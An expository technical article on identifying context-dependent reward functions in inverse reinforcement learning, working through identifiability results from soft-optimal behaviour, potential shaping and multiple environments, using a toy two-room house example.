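# Identifying context-dependent goals from behaviour

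## What it means to recover a goal that depends on context

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a goal, written as a numerical reward, and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. The usual theory of the inverse problem gives the agent a single reward function, but many agents have goals that depend on some input. A doctor may aim for different blood pressures in different patients, and a delivery robot heads for whatever address it reads off the parcel. An observer of such an agent has to recover the rule that connects inputs to goals.

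### States, actions and rewards

The theory describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At every step the agent is in one of a finite set of states and picks one of a finite set of actions. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, and they depend only on the current state and action, whatever happened earlier (hence "Markov"). A reward function attaches a number to each state and action; some papers let it depend on the next state too. Because rewards arrive over time, there is also a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which each step of delay shrinks a reward. An agent that collects r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has a discounted total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

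A policy gives the probability with which the agent takes each action in each state. An optimal policy maximizes the expected discounted total reward from every starting state. The environment consists of the transition probabilities and the discount factor. It excludes the reward because two agents can share an environment and want different things.

A very small case is enough to show most of the difficulties. Take a house with a west room and an east room, and an agent with two actions, stay and move, which always work. A lamp is visible from both rooms. When it is red the agent prefers the west room, and when it is blue the east. Each step in the preferred room pays 1 and each step in the other pays 0. The colour stays the same for a whole episode, and the agent has no way to change it. (The house comes from no published paper, and the calculations on it are derivations.)

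Suppose γ is 0.9 and the lamp is red. An agent that stays in the west room forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that starts in the east room and moves at once gets nothing on the first step and 0.9 × 10 = 9 after that. If it waits one step before moving, it gets 8.1. So the optimal policy under a red lamp is to stay in the west room and to leave the east room. Under a blue lamp, the optimal policy is the reverse.

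The observer sees only the policy and must infer the reward from it. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), stated the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to use it to teach machines skills by example and to find out what natural systems are optimising. They also named the main obstacle, degeneracy, which means that many reward functions make the same policy optimal.

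The inference also needs an assumption about how the agent's goals produce its behaviour. Skalse and Abate, in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), call this assumption a behavioural model and define it as a function from reward functions to policies. Examples include exact optimality and various kinds of noisy optimality. Assuming exact optimality, an observer of the red-lamp policy can conclude that the west room gives at least as much reward as the east, but cannot tell whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 10 and 5.

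### Contexts and the goal map

The lamp is what researchers call a context. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) defines a contextual Markov decision process as a set of contexts, a set of states, a set of actions, and a function that assigns to each context c a decision process with its own transition probabilities, reward function and starting distribution. All these processes share the same states and actions. The house has two of them, one per colour.

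Hallak and colleagues advise against including the lamp's colour in the state, which would give four states: red-west, red-east, blue-west and blue-east. A context does not change within an episode, so the enlarged process splits into parts with no transitions between them, and a learner that treats it as one process generalises worse. For the inverse problem, keeping the context separate also keeps attention on what an observer can learn about one part from another.

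Their problem was rather different from the one here. They had in mind a website that does not know who is visiting it, so the context was hidden. For their analysis, they let the dynamics vary with context but kept the rewards the same. In *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information*, Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2017) made the context visible before each episode begins. Their example is a patient's baseline measurements. Treating every patient as a separate decision process leaves too little data on each, but if all patients are pooled, most of the data is irrelevant to the patient at hand.

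*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues, 2019) introduced the inverse version. An observer watches an expert act optimally in many contexts and tries to learn the mapping from context to reward well enough to act in contexts that never came up. The paper applies this to treating sepsis, where fixed facts such as age and weight affect which treatment is best. The mapping from context to reward is the goal map. It assigns to each context the reward function, or more simply the target, that the agent pursues in it. In the lamp example, the goal map assigns red a reward of 1 for west and 0 for east, and blue the opposite. Both the agent and the observer can see the colour.

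### Convergence to a target that moves

We can describe a goal with rewards, or only by where a system ends up. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* takes the second approach. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies, as does a building site with its workers, who will rebuild a wall that somebody knocks down overnight. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, because a nudge to one ball changes where they all come to rest. A capped bottle of water does not qualify either, because the molecules start and stay inside it, so the target set is no smaller than the basin.

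The agent in the house passes this test when the lamp is red. It ends up in the west room from either start, and it walks back if someone carries it east. An observer could collect episodes under both colours but record only the rooms.

| Lamp | Room at start | Room at end | Distance from target at start | Distance from target at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | west | west | 0 | 0 |
| red | east | west | 1 | 0 |
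| blue | west | east | 1 | 0 |
| blue | east | east | 0 | 0 |

The final rooms are west half the time and east half the time, exactly like the starting rooms. The target set is as large as the basin, as with the bottle. Disturbances look no better, since an agent carried from west to east sometimes returns and sometimes settles where it is. On these records the house contains no optimizing system. The last column reverses the verdict. Measured by its distance from the target for the current colour, the agent starts at 0 or 1, always finishes at 0, and comes back to 0 after a push. (How to choose such a goal-relative measure in general is a problem in its own right.)

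The failure comes from leaving the lamp's colour out of the description. If the observer includes it, there are four configurations and the system settles into two of them. Those two can form a target set, since Flint allows target sets with several members. The failure is also a matter of degree. If the house had ten rooms and only two ever served as targets, the pooled records would still show some convergence. Pooling hides the most when the targets across all contexts cover every place the agent could be. With ten rooms and a different colour for each, the pooled records can include every room as a final room, even though the agent reaches its target every time.

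### The goal map that fits everything

The last two columns of the table require the target for each colour, which the observer does not have. Defining the agent's goal in each context as whatever it did there does not solve this problem, because that rule would fit any behaviour.

Any deterministic policy is optimal for some choice of rewards. In each context, let the reward be 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for every other action. The agent then earns 1 on every step, the maximum possible, so its policy is optimal. Under this construction, a robot that never moves maximises a reward for staying put, and one that shuttles back and forth maximises a reward for moving. A goal map built this way only restates the policy in different notation.

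Claiming that an agent has a goal map rules out some behaviour if we restrict the rewards. Suppose the reward may depend only on the room, and the two rooms must have different rewards. Of the four deterministic policies for each colour, only two can now be optimal: going to the west room and staying there, or going to the east room and staying there. Over two colours, that leaves 4 of the 16 possible behaviours with a goal map, and the parked robot is no longer one of them. But the restriction applies to each colour separately and allows every combination across colours, so an observer who has seen red and blue still can't predict behaviour under green. An observer who can choose what counts as a context can undo even the restriction within colours. If every episode is its own context, an agent that picks a room by coin toss and walks there fits a goal map perfectly.

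Economists met the same problem in the theory of choice. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, consider someone who picks one item from every possible menu drawn from N alternatives. A diner takes chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. No single ranking of the dishes produces both choices, but two rankings do, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The menu is the context here, as the lamp was in the earlier example. If every menu may have its own ranking, any pattern of choice can be explained. In fact, N − 1 rankings are always enough, and the share of choice patterns that need fewer shrinks to zero as N grows. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose counting the rankings an explanation needs, because an explanation that needs more of them explains less.

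The number of rankings is a crude measure, as they admit. A voter who always picks the median candidate on a left–right axis follows a very simple procedure, yet rationalising it takes close to the maximum number of rankings. The diner's two rankings are convincing partly because it is easy to say when each applies. This suggests that the useful restrictions on goal maps will concern how goals vary with context at least as much as the number of different goals.

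The wiki entry *Defining optimization* discusses the same objection for single trajectories, where an observer can always claim that the system was optimising for whatever outcome occurred. The entry treats this as a point to clarify rather than a serious threat. That seems right for one fixed target, because most systems do not converge on a single target from many starting points despite disturbances. This is less reassuring when the target can vary by context and the observer chooses how to divide the contexts after seeing the behaviour.

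The trivial map has no predictive power. Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that a system has beliefs and desires exactly when treating it as a rational agent yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. He contrasts this with astrology, whose prophecies are so vague that almost any event confirms them. He also proposes attributing to a system the desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. This rule is also a restriction, and it comes from the observer rather than from the behaviour.

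### Ambiguity that is only units, and ambiguity that experiments remove

Even a sensible restriction seldom leaves just one candidate, and some of the remaining candidates differ in ways that do not matter. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent with one reward function that depends only on the state. They call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with those states. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes which policies are optimal, so rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) express the same incentives. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. They also include the case of a constant reward, which no experiment can rule out because it makes every policy optimal. They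 therefore ask an algorithm to recover the true reward up to a positive scale factor and an added constant if that reward is not constant, and accept any answer if it is.

Which parts of a reward function are arbitrary depends on the set-up. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh add a known task reward to the agent's private one. Doubling the private reward changes how the agent trades it off against the task, so its scale matters and only an added constant remains arbitrary.

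The other kind, experimental unidentifiability, arises when two reward functions agree on the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment. The two-room house is too small to show this, because once the reward depends only on the room, all rewards that favour the west room are equivalent. Suppose the house also has an attic that pays v, somewhere between 0 and 1, under a red lamp, with doors between all three rooms. The agent goes straight to the west room whatever v is, so an observer cannot learn v from its behaviour. If the door between the attic and the west room is then bricked up, the agent has to leave the attic through the east room. An agent in the attic can stay for a total of 10v, or leave for v + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = v + 8.1. It stays if v is above 0.9 and leaves if v is below, so its choice narrows the range of possible values. Amin and Singh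 give a similar example in a maze, where an agent's walk to a square x leaves open whether a second square y also attracts it, and moving the walls reveals whether it does.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) provide a general vocabulary for this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat a source of data as a function f that turns the true reward R into something observable, such as a policy. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data can distinguish R₁ from R₂. A reward function is identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind determines it uniquely, up to a stated harmless change such as an added constant. It is partially identifiable if unlimited data narrows it only to a set of candidates. Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the recovered reward is used for. Not knowing v is harmless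 for predicting the agent in the original three-room house, but it matters a good deal to someone about to brick up the door.

The same definitions apply to a goal map if the whole map replaces R and the data are the policies in the contexts the observer has seen. In the two-room house, if the agent is exactly optimal and the rewards are non-constant and depend only on the room, the goal map for red and blue is identifiable up to a choice of units for each colour. If the attic is added, the map is only partially identifiable. If there is also a green lamp that nobody has ever switched on, every reward function is still a candidate for green.

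## What behaviour in one context and one environment leaves open

Suppose the lamp in the house always stays blue. An observer who watches for long enough learns the agent's policy exactly, and further watching adds nothing. The conclusions the observer can then draw about the reward depend on the behavioural model. An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its reward than one that never does.

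### Exactly optimal behaviour

Ng and Russell worked out which rewards fit an exactly optimal policy when the reward depends only on the state. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction from 2018, gives their condition. Call the action that the policy takes in each state a₁. Write P₁ for the matrix of transition probabilities under a₁, Pₐ for the matrix under some other action a, I for the identity matrix, and R for the list of rewards, one per state. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every alternative a, no entry of

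(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R

is negative. The part (I − γP₁)⁻¹R lists the discounted totals that the agent collects from each state by following the policy. So the condition compares destinations. On average, a₁ must lead to states worth at least as much as the states that a leads to.

In the house under a blue lamp, a₁ is whichever action ends in the east room, so the condition reduces to R(east) ≥ R(west). Any values that satisfy this inequality fit the observed behaviour, including equal ones. Equal values give the constant reward, which fits every policy and so predicts nothing.

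Ng and Russell added rules for choosing among the candidate rewards. One rule picks the reward under which the best action beats the second-best by the widest margin, with a cap on the size of the rewards. Another penalises large rewards, which tends to leave only a few states with any reward. These rules reflect the observer's preferences and add no evidence about the agent, even though the results look sensible. If rewards in the house must lie between −1 and 1, the margin rule on its own always returns 1 for the east room and −1 for the west, however much or little the agent cares about the difference.

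An exactly optimal agent always takes the better action, even when it is only slightly better. An observer therefore learns how the agent ranks its options, but not how much better one is than another.

### Soft-optimal behaviour and its free numbers

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a soft-optimal agent instead. At each step this agent collects its reward plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of its choice. Entropy is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over the actions. It is zero when the agent is certain to take one particular action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The policy that maximises the discounted total of rewards and bonuses is

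π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ).

V(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, including bonuses. Q(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in s plus the discounted average of V over the next states. The agent takes better actions more often but still sometimes takes worse ones, so an observer can tell how bad an action is from how rarely the agent takes it. If λ is 1 and the agent takes one action four times as often as another, their Q values differ by log 4, or about 1.39. As λ shrinks to zero, the agent becomes exactly optimal and an observer can no longer tell how much worse the other actions are.

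Now let the observer know the policy, the transition probabilities, γ and λ. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues describes every reward that fits. Take any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then there is exactly one reward function under which the agent follows policy π and has v as its value function:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s),

where E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states that may follow.

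Half of the proof shows that every reward that produces π has the form in the theorem for some v. Taking logarithms in the formula for the policy gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Replacing Q(s,a) by r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] and solving for r then gives the theorem's formula with v = V.

The other half shows that every v works. Suppose r is defined by the formula for some v, and let the gap in each state be the agent's actual value V minus v. Substituting r into the equation for V shows that the gap in any state lies between γ times the smallest gap and γ times the largest. The largest gap is therefore at most γ times itself, and since γ is below 1, it cannot be positive. By the same argument, the smallest gap cannot be negative. The gap is therefore zero in every state, so V equals v and the policy is π.

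Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies k − 1 independent numbers per state, because its probabilities must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one per state. In the house, the reward has four numbers and the policy supplies two, so two remain free. One of these is harmless, because adding c to v in both rooms adds (1 − γ)c to every reward, but the other matters.

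The ambiguity arises because Q adds an action's immediate reward to the value of what the action leads to. The agent acts on the sum, so the observer learns nothing about how it is split between the two, and choosing v amounts to choosing that split.

### Three readings of one policy

A numerical example, derived from the theorem, shows what this freedom allows. Suppose λ is 1 and γ is 0.9, and that under the blue lamp, from either room, there is a 0.8 probability that the agent takes the action that ends in the east room. We set v(west) to 0, which fixes the harmless constant, and try three values for v(east).

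| v(east) | Reward for staying west | Reward for moving west to east | Reward for staying east | Reward for moving east to west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 1.54 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| −20 | −1.61 | 17.78 | −2.22 | −21.61 |

If v(east) = 0, an action that ends in the east room has a reward 1.39 higher than one that ends in the west room, wherever the agent starts. The reward comes from the actions themselves, and being in one room rather than the other has no further value to the agent.

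With v(east) = 1.54, the reward no longer depends on the action. The east room gives 1.54 more reward per step than the west room, and the agent goes there because it values being in that room. This is nearly the same preference with the reward arriving one step later, since a reward of 1.54 one step from now is worth 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39 now.

With v(east) = −20, the reward per step is −1.61 for staying in the west room and −2.22 for staying in the east room. The agent still goes east four times out of five. Moving from the west room gives an immediate reward of 17.78 and a discounted future value of 0.9 × (−20) = −18, for a total of −0.22. Staying there gives a reward of −1.61 and a future value of 0. The difference is 1.39, as before. Once in the east room, the agent mostly stays because leaving gives a reward of −21.61. Staying in the east room gives less reward per step than staying in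 the west room whenever v(east) is below about −13.9.

So an agent does not necessarily end up where its reward rate is highest. By Flint's test of convergence, all three agents have the east room as their target, so a goal map that records only targets is the same for all of them. To record rewards instead, we would have to choose one of the three agents' reward functions or one of infinitely many others.

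Cases like the reading with −20 occur in ordinary life. Someone can take a worse-paid job for its signing bonus and then stay because they would have to repay the bonus if they left. An observer who sees only where people work could easily conclude that the job pays well.

The observer can exclude such readings by assuming that the reward depends only on the room. Cao and colleagues work out when a reward of this kind can fit the behaviour and when the assumption is enough to identify it. In the house, such a reward exists only if the agent is equally likely to go east from either room, because both choices are between the same two destinations. No such reward fits an agent that goes east with probability 0.8 from the west room and 0.9 from the east room, so behaviour can refute the assumption. When the probabilities match, the reward is unique up to an added constant, and the answer is 1.54.

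Other floor plans are less helpful. Suppose a hall lies between the rooms, every step from the hall leads into a room, and every step from a room leads back to the hall. Adding 0.9 to the hall's reward and subtracting 1 from each room's would never affect a decision, because a visit to a room always follows a visit to the hall, and the room's discounted change cancels the hall's (0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0). The observer learns how the agent ranks the rooms against each other but not against the hall. Cao and colleagues prove that, when each action has only one possible outcome, only a division of the states like this one prevents an observer from identifying a state-only reward.

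### Potential shaping and redistribution over next states

In the bottom row of the table, the reward for entering the east room is 18 higher than in the top row, the reward for leaving is 20 lower, and the reward for staying is 2 lower. The agent therefore gains 18 when it enters and loses 20 one step later. If it stays, it also gains another 18 at that step, for a net loss of 2. An agent with γ = 0.9 values 20 at the next step at exactly 18 now, so these differences give it no reason to change where it goes.

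Potential shaping generalises the loan. Choose a number Φ(s), the potential, for every state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from s to s′. The loan has Φ(east) = 20 and Φ(west) = 0. Along any path the additions cancel except for the first:

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

Potential shaping changes the agent's total discounted reward by an amount that depends only on its starting state, which it cannot influence. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that such shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same discount factor. Replacing one v with another in Cao and colleagues' formula has the same effect on the reward, averaged over next states, as potential shaping that uses the difference between the two v's as the potential.

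Another ambiguity arises when the reward can also depend on the next state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that neither Ng and Russell nor Cao and colleagues could have found it, because their rewards did not depend on the next state. Suppose the door in the house sticks one time in ten. Raising the reward for getting through by 1 and lowering the reward for getting stuck by 9 changes the average reward by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. The agent has to choose before it knows whether the door will stick, so only the average matters and its behaviour stays the same. The observer therefore cannot tell whether the agent enjoys getting through or dreads getting stuck.

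Skalse and colleagues use the term S′-redistribution for any change to the reward that keeps its average over next states the same for each state and action. This includes arbitrary changes to the rewards for impossible transitions. If the reward depends only on the state and action, there is nothing to redistribute. Redistribution is harmless as long as the transition probabilities stay the same, but it can make a recovered reward useless once they change.

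A soft-optimal policy provably determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution, with no other ambiguity. The same holds for a Boltzmann-rational agent, which also chooses by an exponential rule but rates each action as if it would act optimally afterwards.

For exactly optimal agents, they consider a policy that gives every optimal action some probability. This version of optimality excludes the constant reward in the house, because an agent with that reward would sometimes go west. A large class of optimality-preserving transformations remains. Each one starts with any choice of a number Ψ(s) for each state as the new value function. The new reward for each optimal action must then average Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s′)], and the new reward for every other action can be anything that averages less. This leaves one free number per state, as with soft-optimal agents, plus a range of possible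 rewards for every action that the agent rejects. In the house, all four rewards can vary independently within limits if the agent is exactly optimal, but if it is soft-optimal, only two can vary independently, and they determine the other two.

In practice, an observer sees an agent's paths rather than its whole policy, and mistakes are informative here too. Suppose the agent in the house with the attic starts in the west or east room. If it is exactly optimal and has no reason to visit the attic, the observer learns only that the attic is not worth the detour, and never sees what the agent would do there. A soft-optimal agent eventually enters the attic, so the observer sees its choices there too.

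### Ordering sources of data by ambiguity

These comparisons are examples of an ordering that Skalse and colleagues define for all sources of data about a reward. One source is no more ambiguous than another if any two rewards that produce the same data from the first also produce the same data from the second. The table gives some of their results.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What stays open |
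|---|---|
| A policy that uses every optimal action | Any optimality-preserving transformation |
| A soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| The function Q | Redistribution |
| The total reward of every possible episode | Potential shaping with zero potential in the starting states, and the rewards of transitions that no episode can reach |
| Noisy comparisons between pieces of episodes | The rewards of impossible transitions |

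In the last row, a judge sees two stretches of behaviour and says which is better, making fewer errors as the difference in total reward grows. If the judge never erred, the observer would learn only the order of the stretches, and doubling all rewards would not change the judgements. The frequency of errors reveals the size of the differences, as it does with the soft-optimal agent. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. The same caution applies to the 1.54 in the house. An observer who believes that λ is 2 will infer 3.08 from the same policy, and wrong behavioural models can lead to worse errors.

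Anything an observer could compute from Q, including a policy, is at least as ambiguous about the goal as Q is. A better algorithm therefore cannot recover information that an earlier step in the calculation has lost.

Uses of a reward fit into the same ordering. A use tolerates the ambiguity of a source if all the rewards that the source leaves open give the same result. Computing an optimal policy for the same environment tolerates a lot of ambiguity. For example, any of the three readings of the blue-lamp agent would give the same policy, since an exactly optimal agent would always go east under each of them. But this use does not always tolerate the ambiguity of error-free comparisons, which give only an order, because in an environment with chance outcomes the best action can depend on how much better one outcome is than another.

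Some pairs of sources are incomparable because each settles something that the other leaves open. For example, Q rules out potential shaping but not redistribution, while the total rewards of whole episodes rule out redistribution but not all potential shaping. Combining two such sources always reduces the ambiguity. But most sources are ambiguous in similar ways as long as the environment stays fixed, so Skalse and colleagues expect data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity more.

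### Continuous spaces and deadlines

The theorems so far assume finitely many states and actions, which excludes a robot arm whose joints can take any angle. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for tasks that last a fixed number of steps. There too, two rewards give a soft-optimal agent the same distribution over paths if and only if they differ by potential shaping, ignoring differences in situations the agent has zero probability of meeting.

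The paper also covers rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The house also illustrates this case (again as a derivation). Let w be the agent's reward for being in the east room and u its reward for taking an action that ends there. The policy then fixes only the combination u + 0.9w = 1.39. The three readings are the points with w = 0, w = 1.54 and w = −20, and no amount of data can determine where on this line the agent lies. The paper's main result is that the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed paths. This rate is fast, but the error measure does not count differences along such a line.

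In their set-up the reward may differ from step to step. If it is the same at every step, a known deadline can resolve the ambiguity within a single environment. Cao and colleagues prove this for cases where the observer knows what the agent receives at the end and the possible paths are varied enough. A deadline helps because an agent on its last step has no future to consider, so its choice depends only on immediate rewards. Suppose the agent in the house receives nothing after its last step. If it likes the actions themselves, it still chooses the action that ends in the east with probability 0.8. If it likes the room, both actions give the same reward, so it chooses each with probability 0.5. With the loan, ending the last step in the east room gives the agent a new 18 that it never has to repay, so it almost always goes or stays east.

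### The same ambiguity in econometrics

Economists had met this problem earlier, in models of schooling, retirement and fertility decisions. In a dynamic discrete choice model, a person repeatedly picks one of several alternatives. The utility of each alternative is a term that depends on the person's observable situation, plus a random shock that the person sees but the economist does not. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with mean zero and unit scale, the person behaves exactly like a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1. Choices alone therefore cannot show whether someone is randomising or responding to unseen shocks.

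Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, determined how much of a dynamic discrete choice model the data leave unidentified. In their two-period analysis, the economist has to fix the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the person's present and future preferences for one reference alternative before exactly one set of utilities for the other alternatives fits the data. Different assumptions lead to other utilities that fit just as well.

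The preferences for the reference alternative correspond to the free number per state in Cao and colleagues' theorem. The discount factor and the noise are additional unknowns here, whereas Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows both. In the house, the rewards with v(east) = 0 produce the same policy for every γ, because v drops out of the formula. These rewards therefore also fit an agent with γ = 0, which cares only about the present step. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent.

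Econometricians usually remove the remaining freedom by setting the reward for one action in each state to zero. Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, and every soft-optimal policy does fit some reward of that form. But the choice of action affects what the inferred reward seems to say about the agent's preferences. If the reward is zero for going to or staying in the west room, the agent in the house appears to prefer actions that end in the east room, which each have a reward of 1.39. If the reward is instead zero for staying put in either room, moving east has a reward of 13.86 and moving west has a reward of −13.86, so the same agent appears to have no preference between the rooms but a strong preference for moving east over moving west.

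Magnac and Thesmar also show that, once the discount factor and the distribution of shocks are fixed, the economist can recover from the data the difference in value between two plans. The agent either takes alternative i now and the reference alternative next, or takes the reference alternative both times. Under both plans, it chooses freely afterwards. In the house, the reference alternative is the action that ends in the west room. Under all three readings, going east from the west room and coming straight back is worth 1.39 more than staying there for two steps.

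The readings agree because both plans start and finish in the west room. Over n steps, potential shaping changes a plan's total discounted reward by γⁿ times the potential at the end, minus the potential at the start, and this change is the same for both plans. Staying east for good and staying west for good share neither a start nor an end, so the observer cannot tell which the agent would find more rewarding.

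## Observing the same goal in several environments

When an agent moves to a new environment, its reward function can stay the same while the values of its states change, because the agent can reach different states or weighs future rewards differently. Observing the agent's policy in one environment leaves one number per state undetermined in the reward function. An observer who sees the policies in both environments can use the differences between them to determine these numbers. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are enough if they differ in the right way.

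### Cancelling the reward

Suppose a soft-optimal agent follows policy π₁ in an environment with discount factor γ₁, and policy π₂ in an environment with discount factor γ₂. Its value functions there are v₁ and v₂. The formula for a single environment then gives two expressions for the same reward:

r(s,a) = λ log π₁(a|s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] + v₁(s)

r(s,a) = λ log π₂(a|s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)] + v₂(s)

E₁ and E₂ average over the next states in the respective environment. Subtracting one line from the other removes the reward:

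v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] − v₂(s) + γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)] = λ log(π₂(a|s)/π₁(a|s)).

The observer knows everything on the right side of the equation. The left side is linear in the unknown values, and there is one such equation for each pair of state and action. With n states and k actions, that gives n × k equations in 2n unknowns. An observer who solves them for v₁ can substitute it into the first formula to calculate the reward.

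The blue-lamp agent is an example (the calculations on the house are again derivations). With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, it goes to or stays in the east room with probability 0.8, which fits the readings with v(east) = 0, 1.54 and −20. If the observer also sees the agent in the same house with a discount factor of 0.5, perhaps because episodes there are likelier to end after each step, the three readings predict different behaviour.

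| v(east) at γ = 0.9 | What the agent is after | Probability of going east at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | actions that end in the east room | 0.80 |
| 1.54 | being in the east room | 0.68 |
| −20 | a payment on entry, at the price of a loss one step later | above 0.999 |

An agent that likes the actions themselves gets its reward at once, so the discount factor makes no difference to it. One that likes being in the room gets its reward a step later, and lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.5 leaves that reward with little more than half its former weight. For the agent with the loan, a repayment of 20 at the next step used to cancel a payment of 18 exactly, but with γ = 0.5 the repayment weighs only 10, so the agent now gains from the loan.

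The log-odds of going east at discount factor γ₂ are 1.386 − (0.9 − γ₂) × v(east). If the observer sees a probability of 0.68 at γ₂ = 0.5, the log-odds are 0.770 and v(east) = (1.386 − 0.770)/0.4 = 1.54, which is positive, so the agent likes the room.

### When two environments are different enough

Two environments can differ and still leave the same ambiguity. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the statement

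w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s′)] for every state and action

can hold only when at least one of the functions w₁ and w₂ is constant. The left side lists the changes to the reward that leave behaviour in the first environment as it was, and the right side does the same for the second. So the condition requires that no change escape detection in both environments, apart from adding a constant. The four rewards in the house make up a four-dimensional space, in which each environment leaves the observer with a plane of candidates. If the environments are value-distinguishing, the two planes meet in a line, and moving along that line adds the same number to all four rewards.

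Their Theorem 2 states that if two soft-optimal agents share a reward function and act in value-distinguishing environments, the observer can recover that reward up to an added constant. The theorem also covers the case where no reward fits both policies. Infinitely many rewards can always explain a single policy, but an arbitrary pair of policies will usually have no common explanation, because the pair gives more equations than there are unknown values.

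The definition is awkward to check, since it speaks of all pairs of functions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. They collect the coefficients of the equations in a matrix with one row per state and action and one column per unknown value, and compute its rank, which is the number of rows left after discarding every row that is a combination of others. For the house with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the matrix is:

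| Equation | v₁(west) | v₁(east) | v₂(west) | v₂(east) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay in the west room | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| stay in the east room | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| move from west to east | 1 | −0.9 | −1 | 0.5 |
| move from east to west | −0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

The two rows for staying have the same sum as the two rows for moving, so one row is redundant and the rank is 3. The rank cannot be 4, because adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour. Adding 1, for example, raises both entries of v₁ by 10 and both entries of v₂ by 2, and every equation still holds.

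The highest possible rank is therefore 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. Rolland and colleagues prove that the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix reaches this rank, and that this test is equivalent to the value-distinguishing condition. The test extends to more environments. With three, the matrix has three blocks of unknowns and must reach rank 3|S| − 1. If the test fails, the observer can't recover the reward but may still be able to predict behaviour in some further environments.

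Rolland and colleagues first ran the test on randomly generated environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the same size that Cao and colleagues had used. In that earlier experiment the algorithm recovered the reward, but nobody had checked whether the theorem's condition held. Rolland and colleagues found a rank of 35, which is 2 × 18 − 1, for all 100 random seeds. This is expected, since there are 90 equations for 36 unknowns and random numbers rarely contain regularities that would lower the rank. Regularities are common in environments that are designed or occur in nature, so the result is weak evidence about those. For example, a variable that the agent cannot influence, such as the weather, makes the test fail no matter how many environments are observed.

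In their other experiment, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of 100 squares, and with some probability a random disturbance sends it to a neighbouring square instead. The reward depends on both the square and the move, with penalties of 30 for going right, 20 for down and 10 for left. The two environments had disturbance probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 and the same discount factor of 0.9. The pair passed the test, and the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant. An observer who assumed that the reward depends only on the square would necessarily have inferred the wrong reward.

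### Two discount factors in one environment

The test becomes simpler if the two environments differ only in their discount factor. Subtracting each other action's transition matrix from that of one chosen action, then stacking the differences, gives a single matrix. Rolland and colleagues prove that two different discount factors identify the reward if and only if this matrix has rank |S| − 1.

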